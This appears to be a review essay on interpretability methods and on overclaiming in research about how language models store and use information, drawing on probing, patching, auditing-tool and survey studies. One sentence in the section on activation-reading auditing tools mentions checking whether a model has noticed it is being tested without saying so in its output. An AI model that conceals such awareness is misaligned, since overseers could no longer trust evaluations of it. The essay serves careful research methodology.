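Reading information from inside a model does not show that the model uses it, and this is a problem in practice. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied how language models predict sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a system moves between hidden states and each state produces visible symbols with certain probabilities. For example, a machine might print mostly A when it is working and mostly B when it is faulty. Predicting the next letter well requires a running estimate, or belief, of which state the machine is in.

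Dai and colleagues began with outputs alone, comparing the predictions of 12 models with those of several known algorithms on 75 kinds of sequence. No algorithm matched the models throughout, though three classes remained plausible. They then proved that a transformer could carry out any of the three, so neither the outputs nor the architecture was enough to decide between them.

They next trained probes on Qwen-3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers, and ran patching tests on 1,024 pairs of sequences that should lead to different beliefs. They used three kinds of patch, each more specific than the last:

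- The first replaced the whole activation at one layer and position.
- The second replaced only a few directions in which the activations vary most.
- The third made the smallest change that would cause the probe to read the new belief.

All three could steer the model's predictions, except in the first three layers on sequences where the hidden state matters most. The probe could already read the belief in those layers, but the model didn't depend on it there, since even replacing the whole activation didn't change the prediction. A likely reason is that the patch changed only one position, so later layers could still get the original information from the symbols before it.

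Whether a model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. Probes could easily read the prediction of a simple method that looks only at the latest symbol. Patching this prediction had almost no effect when the model needed to track the hidden state, but it worked almost as well as patching the best possible belief about that state when the latest symbol nearly identified it.

In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe fitted well but every kind of patch failed. Dai and colleagues treat this as another case of a model containing information it doesn't use. That may be right, but their measure compares the patched answer with the answer the algorithm predicts, and OLMo-2-1B performs below the optimum on this task. If researchers replace the whole last-layer activation at the last position with the one from the new sequence, the model should give its usual answer for that sequence.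 When that answer differs from the algorithm's, the patch counts as a failure even if it transferred everything. Comparing the patched answers with the model's usual answers would remove this problem.

Their main conclusion, that the models approximate the best prediction with a method based on a short window of recent symbols, has a similar problem. Patches based on this method had the strongest effects across both kinds of sequence. But the representation they patched for this method is its predicted logits for the next symbol, which should be close to the model's own output whenever the two make similar predictions. Changing it could steer the model regardless of which algorithm produced the prediction. The evidence for a short window is much better in a tiny transformer they trained on a single hidden Markov model, where they found almost no difference between the learned output weights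 and those the theory predicts.

### Backup components

Removing an important component can mislead in the opposite way, by making it look irrelevant. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy "Mary" to the answer. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead.

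Suppose either of two heads can supply Pennington's year. Removing either one alone leaves accuracy at 95 per cent, but removing both cuts it to 20 per cent. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered. With hundreds of heads, testing every pair is slow and testing every larger group is impossible, so a small effect from removing one component is weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use it.

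Backups also complicate the positive result. A head that becomes active only after another has failed is not part of the model's ordinary computation, though the model can use it. Researchers can find out which heads supply the year in an undisturbed run by patching the paths between components and leaving the rest of the network alone. They may still need to disable the backups before they can claim to have removed a fact.

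### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether complete access to a network is enough to narrow the possible explanations of its computation to one. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

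They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then asked what logical operation each neuron in a circuit might perform, given how its activations depend on the neurons before it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that might carry out their steps. A match counted as perfect if every intervention on those neurons changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The problem therefore affects strict intervention tests as well as correlational evidence.

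As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network could contain several copies of it. A circuit that works alone may also be a backup that the full network doesn't rely on. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very little behaviour to account for. The number of explanations fell significantly when the team trained networks to compute more logical functions at once, up to four. Richer tasks may therefore reduce the number of explanations, though the team found 3,209 working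 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model in this way. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ from small ones, but they argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears with size. Whether the problem matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the 159 matches will correctly predict what happens after the interventions it covers. But a developer who wants to remove a capability may disable one circuit and leave another that produces the same behavior. A search also can't find an algorithm that isn't among its candidates, as with the clock and the pizza.

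### Stating the causal question

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by saying exactly what they want to know before they choose a method. Shruti Joshi and colleagues make this case in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), using a ladder of causal questions from the work of Judea Pearl. Applied to Pennington's year, the three rungs are:

- Association: do the activations at an inventor's name vary with the year of induction?
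- Intervention: does changing those activations change the year the model gives?
- Counterfactual: in this particular run, would the model still have answered 2018 if a certain head had been off?

Evidence of a correlation doesn't justify a claim about the effect of an intervention, and evidence about an intervention's general effect doesn't justify a claim about what would have happened in a particular run. A probe provides the first kind of evidence and patching the second. Studies of people usually can't establish what would have happened in a particular case, because nobody can repeat the same moment with one thing changed. This is easier with a language model, since a researcher can rerun the prompt with the same random choices and one attention head switched off. The result applies to that one run, and other components may still compensate for the missing head and hide its usual contribution.

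Joshi and colleagues also recommend naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if calculated exactly. For example, the estimand could be the average patching effect at the last token of the name in layer 15, across all inductees and a stated set of phrasings, in one named model. Readers can then see which people, sentences and models the result covers, whereas "where the model stores the year" is too vague to show this.

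Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a group of hypotheses that the available evidence can't separate. Replacing Pennington's whole activation with Edison's can't show whether the year or the identity was transferred, so those two hypotheses belong to one class until the researchers add the question about her birth. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found form a much larger class. A study can establish which class is right without identifying the mechanism, and researchers can report this accurately if they have worked out beforehand which hypotheses their evidence can separate.

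Reports of interventions need to state their scope, especially when the conditions are unusual. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a pattern of activation associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated statements that it was the bridge.

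Beckmann and Queloz regard the feature as a working counterpart of a concept because it is sensitive, specific and able to affect the output. Its sensitivity and specificity are good evidence of what it detects. The intervention shows that a very large change to the feature can take over the model's answers, but it is weak evidence of how much the feature contributes at ordinary strength when someone asks for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco. Turning the feature down to its average and measuring how many correct answers the model loses would be a better test of its role in recall.

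### Why internal findings need behavioural tests

Some philosophers think studies of internals wrongly put internals before behavior. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions in language models. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while what a person accepts can change with the practical stakes.

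A probe that detects when a model treats a statement as true would probably respond in both cases. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers have to vary the evidence, the stakes and the setting, and observe what the model does, to tell the cases apart. The same applies to the ordinary claim that a model "knows" a year. Finding 2018 in the activations for one sentence doesn't show whether the model would rely on that year in a long conversation or after a user insists on 2019.

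They support this with examples from a 2017 criticism of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight. In another example, researchers had mapped how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover a small area. When they tried small-area signals in the laboratory, they found a filtering mechanism that earlier experiments had missed.

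The argument is convincing about how to choose and interpret internal experiments. Even the tests of Pennington's year depend on behaviour, because the researchers need the right answers to train the probe and the logits to measure the patch's effect. The argument is less convincing as evidence that probes can't detect distinctions such as that between belief and acceptance. Researchers could vary the stakes in their prompts and train a probe on the results. Friedman and Duede say that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself, which makes it difficult but not impossible.

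Behaviour alone does not show which mechanism produced it. In Yetman's example, a driver called Maha collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, tried every street or followed a rule such as always turning right. Friedman and Duede could accept this and still insist that we need to know what Maha can do, and where she gets lost, before we look for a map.

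### Reading activations compared with reading the transcript

Tools that read a model's internals can also produce impressive descriptions that add little to what is already clear from the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such descriptions add for three tools that Anthropic and others have used to audit models. The first is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, the second describes each activation in ordinary language, and the third breaks activations into features with short labels.

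The team first used an automated system to find odd behaviour and test its causes by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict the results of such edits without running them. It saw the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. In some conditions it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. Its score was the chance that it would rate an edit that substantially changed the behaviour above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1.

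| What Claude Opus 4.8 could use | Score on 1,294 proposed edits |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and answers about activations | 0.810 |
| Transcript and descriptions of activations | 0.808 |
| Transcript and labelled features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was similar when Qwen3-8B replaced Gemma and when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini-3.1-Pro did considerably worse with two of the tools than with the transcript alone.

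The tools were sometimes useful. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. Based on the transcript, the predictor first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. But the descriptions of the activations repeated a stock phrase about optimisation and never mentioned the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor revised its explanation and was right, because Gemma made the same mistake when given the fragment alone.

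In another case, Gemma filled in a streamer's name, "xqc", which it had taken from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that the default didn't matter. Overall, the descriptions made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that worked and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on the others. The descriptions usually covered both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 3 of the 479 edits that worked.

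The task measured whether reading activations helps an AI system predict the effect of changing a prompt. It didn't measure whether the tools describe the activations accurately or can help locate a stored fact, and it excluded patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against the stronger steps in the test of Pennington's year. Most of the behaviours were simple, and all had causes that someone could check by editing the prompt. Companies mainly use these tools when no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model has detected that it is being tested without mentioning this in its output.

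In a summary for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues say that causal claims based on the tools' outputs "should only be treated as suggestive evidence" until the tools do better. They also point out that most case studies in Anthropic's reports on new models don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had suggested why a model behaved oddly, and compared the tool's explanations with guesses based only on a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning had reached the right one. The tool's output suggested that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.1 only a description of the behaviour and asked for likely causes, it put the same explanation first in all ten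 attempts. The tool may still have supplied evidence for an explanation that Opus could only guess, but confirming it would require finding the wrong answer in the training data, or removing the memory and checking whether the model stopped repeating that answer.

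## Surveys of the literature: common overclaims and wording that fits the evidence

Claims that go beyond the evidence appear in papers that examine a model's internals as well as in papers that measure only outputs. Several recent surveys give some idea of how common such claims are, though each measures something slightly different from the number of unsupported mechanism claims.

### What the surveys measured

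In a chapter on cognition, van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence about language models into three levels. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's answers. Representational evidence comes from what researchers can decode from its activations, and mechanistic evidence comes from interventions that test whether the model uses that information. They rate how much evidence exists at each level for five topics, including world models (such as an internal map or game board) and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe).

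| Topic | Behavioural | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic understanding | Extensive | Growing | Sparse |
| World models | Growing | Growing | Growing |
| Theory of mind | Extensive | Sparse | Sparse |
| Self-knowledge | Growing | Sparse | Sparse |
| Consciousness | Sparse | Hardly any | Sparse |

The survey says that behavioural evidence "dominates everywhere", which is a little too strong, because it gives world models the same rating at all three levels. For models that act as agents, it lists no mechanistic studies on any of the five topics. The ratings are judgements, each with a few representative studies, and not counts of papers. They also don't show how many papers overclaim, since behavioural evidence is fine for a behavioural claim.

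Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited papers that do examine internals and checked whether those using causal language state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result would establish the claimed cause. For example, a change in the answer after patching a few attention heads identifies the mechanism only if the patch didn't work through some other route.

They first chose ten papers, including several pioneering ones, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a measure of success, such as the size of a patch's effect, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it. Three more added caveats but didn't clearly separate the measure from the claim. The remaining two separated them clearly, and both were about how such methods fail. In one, Makelov and colleagues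 patched the direction that seemed to carry a piece of information, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it changed the behaviour in the same way.

Two people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 has a dedicated section on assumptions, but this adds very little to the first audit because an abstract can't show whether the main text has one. The two coders agreed about the disclosure of assumptions for only 57 per cent of papers, and the reported statistics imply that chance alone would give about 42 per cent. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a measure of success for an argument about causes, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They accept that their samples can't show how common the problem is in the field.

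*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied overstatement of every kind in 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences. It included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Eight language models selected the evidence for each claim and scored how far its wording went beyond that evidence, from 0 to 1. Two people with PhD-level training also rated 30 claims. Their ratings agreed with the automated scores at 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

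The team then trained a model on these scores and gave it four wordings of one claim, each with the same evidence. A wording with "formally prove" scored 0.85, while one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The scorer's explanations cited emphatic words such as "consistent" and "formally prove". The scorer may be less sensitive to ordinary verbs like "retrieves", which can overstate the evidence just as much.

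Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how far researchers describe nonhuman things as though they were people. Their method hides the name of the thing in a sentence and uses RoBERTa to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. Cheng and colleagues then calculate

score = log [P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)]

In an example from Cheng's Stanford lecture, "The AI understands" becomes a choice between "she understands" and "it understands". The score would be 0 if the two were equally likely and about 1.1 if "she" were three times as likely.

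Scores in research papers rose steadily over 15 years and were highest in papers about language models. This is good evidence that style changed, but the score is a poor measure of mechanism claims. People say that a hard drive stores files and a database retrieves records, so "stores" and "retrieves" go naturally with "it" and may barely raise the score. "The model struggles" probably scores higher, although it may mean only that the model often gives wrong answers.

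None of these four studies counts how many papers that measure only outputs make claims about mechanisms. To find out, researchers could draw papers at random and have two people read each one in full. Each reader would record the strongest mechanism claim and the strongest evidence for it, separately for the abstract and the main text.

### An old complaint

Drew McDermott made the same complaint long before there were large language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he criticised his colleagues in AI for using "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's glossary explains these as names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, given to parts of a program without evidence that the parts do what the names suggest. McDermott suggested renaming such a component G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something.

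Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) updated the complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They objected to technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings and to papers that present speculation as explanation.

### Seven common overreaches

The same few mistakes recur in recent papers, including some careful ones:

- A word defined by a test regains its ordinary meaning, as when Calderon and colleagues move from "encodes" to "stores".
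- The evidence rules out one explanation, and the authors declare another. Van Duijn and colleagues rule out a general inability to reverse facts, because models can reverse those in the prompt, and infer that the reversal curse "reflects how facts are stored during training". But the trouble could still lie in recall.
- The authors edit a text but describe a change to a process. In their filler experiment, Gekhman and colleagues changed only the text of the trace, but concluded that the model uses the extra tokens to compute.
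- Two scores become two systems. Calderon and colleagues separate storage from access, although a single strength for each fact could produce much the same scores.
- A likeness to human memory stands in for evidence. "Factual priming" takes its name from a theory in psychology, but a model that names the tenth king of Nepal after a list of the other nine may have worked by elimination.
- The authors take a model's failure to say something as a sign that the information is absent. In one test of theory of mind, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and the model has to say where he will look. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format and still give the right completion a higher probability.
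- The abstract drops the paper's caveat. The abstract of *Words Speak Louder Than Order* states that repetition between two documents "drives" Gemma 4's preference for the first. The section on limitations explains that the design can't separate repetition from another difference between the conditions, and makes no claim that repetition has an independent effect.

### Papers that state their limits

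Apart from that sentence in its abstract, *Words Speak Louder Than Order* is a good model for behavioural research. It says its results support "nothing yet" about mechanism, and it states specific limits on individual numbers. The preference for the first document varied about fivefold with the wording of the prompt, so the paper treats its size as a property of the template rather than the model. It also reports that presenting a document as official or recent had about four times as much influence as its position, but warns that this ratio describes one condition in which the heading and body text always changed together, so their separate contributions are unknown. Specific limits like these are more useful than a general disclaimer because they show readers which conclusions not to draw.

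Researchers can also decide beforehand what each word will mean. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared language models' representations with recordings of brain activity. Jia uses "correspondence" for any reproducible statistical association, and "alignment" only for an association that passes several stricter tests. One test is whether the model's representations predict brain activity better than controls such as random numbers or shuffled words.

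None of the 146 combined comparisons qualified as alignment. Jia could have reported many successes under a looser rule, since 196 of 414 predictive comparisons beat a simple baseline. Jia also checked that the tests could detect alignment by planting an artificial signal in simulated data, and the signal passed every test. A behavioural study of recall could take similar precautions by saying that a model "stores" a fact only when the fact passes a control for guessing, and by checking that control with facts the researchers had taught the model.

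Lin and Liu want this kind of disclosure to be required for publication. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each important one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption were false. Lin and Liu accept that such a section could become boilerplate, so they want reviewers to judge its substance. The section would also suit papers that measure only outputs, where the most useful entry would probably be a rival mechanism that predicts the same answers.

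### Which verbs need which evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to justify using each of five common verbs in its ordinary sense. Authors can use a verb more loosely if they define it and keep to that definition in their conclusions.

| Verb | What it asserts | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "answers" | A pattern in the outputs | Repeated samples, with the prompts and settings stated |
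| "can use" | Information in the weights or the prompt affects the answer | For the weights, right answers without the fact in the prompt, more often than guessing would allow. For the prompt, answers that change when the information changes |
| "stores" | The weights hold information specific to this fact | If the model can give the right answer, a control that rules out working it out from related facts. If it can't, a probe with controls for plausible guesses, and evidence that the model can use what the probe reads |
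| "retrieves" | A step inside the model brings the fact from the weights to the answer | An intervention at a place chosen beforehand that changes this answer as predicted and leaves other facts alone |
| "computes by" | The model follows a particular series of steps | Interventions on intermediate results that change the answer as those steps predict, or a theorem that lets outputs rule out every other procedure |

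Two cases that van Duijn and colleagues describe show why good predictions aren't enough for the lower rows. In the first, researchers trained a small model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, which supports only a claim about its outputs. But probes could also recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is good evidence that the model computes its moves from a representation of the board.

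The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board state themselves. Other researchers later found that simpler probes also succeeded, as long as they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

In the second case, researchers trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. Although the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced unlikely but valid detours. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the predictions, it was full of impossible streets. It would have been accurate to say that the models predict the next turn on ordinary routes. Saying that they had learned a map of Manhattan, though a natural conclusion from the near-perfect predictions, would have led readers to expect them to cope with a closed road.

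### Two claims rewritten

Authors can always avoid overstatement by saying less, but a good rewrite keeps every claim the evidence supports and removes the rest. In James and colleagues' example, the wording that scored 0.1 was only that one process is "one of several dynamics", which is unlikely to be wrong.

Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, claim that "verbatim in-context retrieval developed in a sudden transition" after about 1 per cent of training. They gave Pythia models of several sizes short stories in which someone reads a list of three nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. They measured each model's loss on a noun, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it, and defined retrieval as

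1 − (loss on the repeated noun / loss on its first appearance)

Suppose a model gives "patience" a probability of 1 in 1,024 the first time and 1 in 2 the second. The loss falls from 10 to 1, so the retrieval score is 90 per cent. In this example, a score of 80 per cent, about what the two smallest models reached, would mean a probability of only 1 in 4. The larger models scored close to 100 per cent.

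Armeni and colleagues included a good control, in which the second list contained different nouns. The loss then changed by less than 10 per cent, so the improvement depended on the words in the first list. This supports "can use" from the table, but "retrieval" suggests a particular step inside the model.

The comparison with people goes further beyond the evidence. Armeni and colleagues describe the ability as short-term memory, which they say researchers believe to be "the core computation underlying human cognition". A person who has put the list away has to remember it, whereas the list is still in the model's input. A version that fits the evidence would be:

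"Early in training, Pythia models of all the sizes we tested became much better at predicting nouns on their second appearance. This happened only when the lists matched, so the models were using the first list to predict the second."

The second claim comes from Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, whose abstract concludes that "LLM decision mechanisms are distinct from human ones". They asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine one. According to a theory by Bordalo and colleagues, people first put a purchase into a category like these, and the category then changes how much weight they give to quality and price. The value of an option is

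value = a × quality − b × price

where a and b are the two weights. Presenting the purchase as a treat should raise a relative to b.

All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the prompt presented it as a treat, as people do. For the ten models whose token scores were available, Sun and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the choices were to quality and price. Presenting the purchase as a treat was predicted to raise sensitivity to quality and lower sensitivity to price. Both changes appeared in 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type, and only one appeared in 62 per cent. In the other 12 per cent, both sensitivities moved in the opposite direction.

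Some of that 62 per cent may still fit the theory. If a falls from 4 to 3 and b from 2 to 1, sensitivity to quality falls, which counts as a mismatch. But the ratio of a to b rises from 2 to 3, and Sun and colleagues themselves derive a rise in this ratio from the theory.

The paper is candid about other limits. No people answered the same questions, so the comparison relies on the theory and on earlier studies. Sun and colleagues write that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism, but that different behaviour does imply distinct ones. The second half is true only in a weak sense. Two systems could follow the same steps and choose differently because they had different experience, and in this theory the category depends partly on a person's past purchases. Elsewhere in the paper, they also make their conclusion conditional on the theory being right about people, a condition missing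 from the abstract. With these limits included, the claim becomes:

"Presenting a purchase as a treat made all 12 models more likely to choose the premium product. One theory of human choice predicts how this framing should change sensitivity to price and quality, but the models' sensitivity to both changed as predicted in only 26 per cent of the cases we could measure. If the theory is right about people, the models may weigh price and quality differently than people do."

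### Is "recall" harmless shorthand?

Some researchers would find these rewrites pedantic. Programmers have talked about computer memory for decades, and nobody takes them to mean that computers remember the way people do. "The model recalls the year" is shorter than "the model gives the right year when the prompt doesn't contain it", and specialists know what it means. Spelling out every verb this way would make a paper tiresome to read.

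The objection holds for many sentences. One way to identify them is to replace the verb with an empty label, as McDermott suggested, or with the test that defines it. If the paper's conclusions still follow, the word was only shorthand. Most of Armeni and colleagues' results pass this check. For example, their finding that larger models learn the task early in training is just as interesting if "retrieval" is replaced with "a fall in loss on repeated nouns".

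Calderon and colleagues' suggestion that further gains may depend less on scale is less well supported, because it depends on "encode" and "recall" meaning two separate stages inside the model. If both words are replaced with their definitions, the premise is only that the strongest models nearly always pass the easier test and often fail the harder one. A larger model might still do better on the harder test.

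Cheng and colleagues found that news headlines describe technology in more human terms than the research papers they cite. This suggests that careful definitions in a paper may not reach people who read about it in the news. It doesn't show that the papers' wording caused the difference or misled anyone.

A claim can avoid human-like verbs and still be incautious. "The model merely parrots its training data" and "it only matches patterns" are both claims about mechanism. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial" for the mistake of dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human enough.
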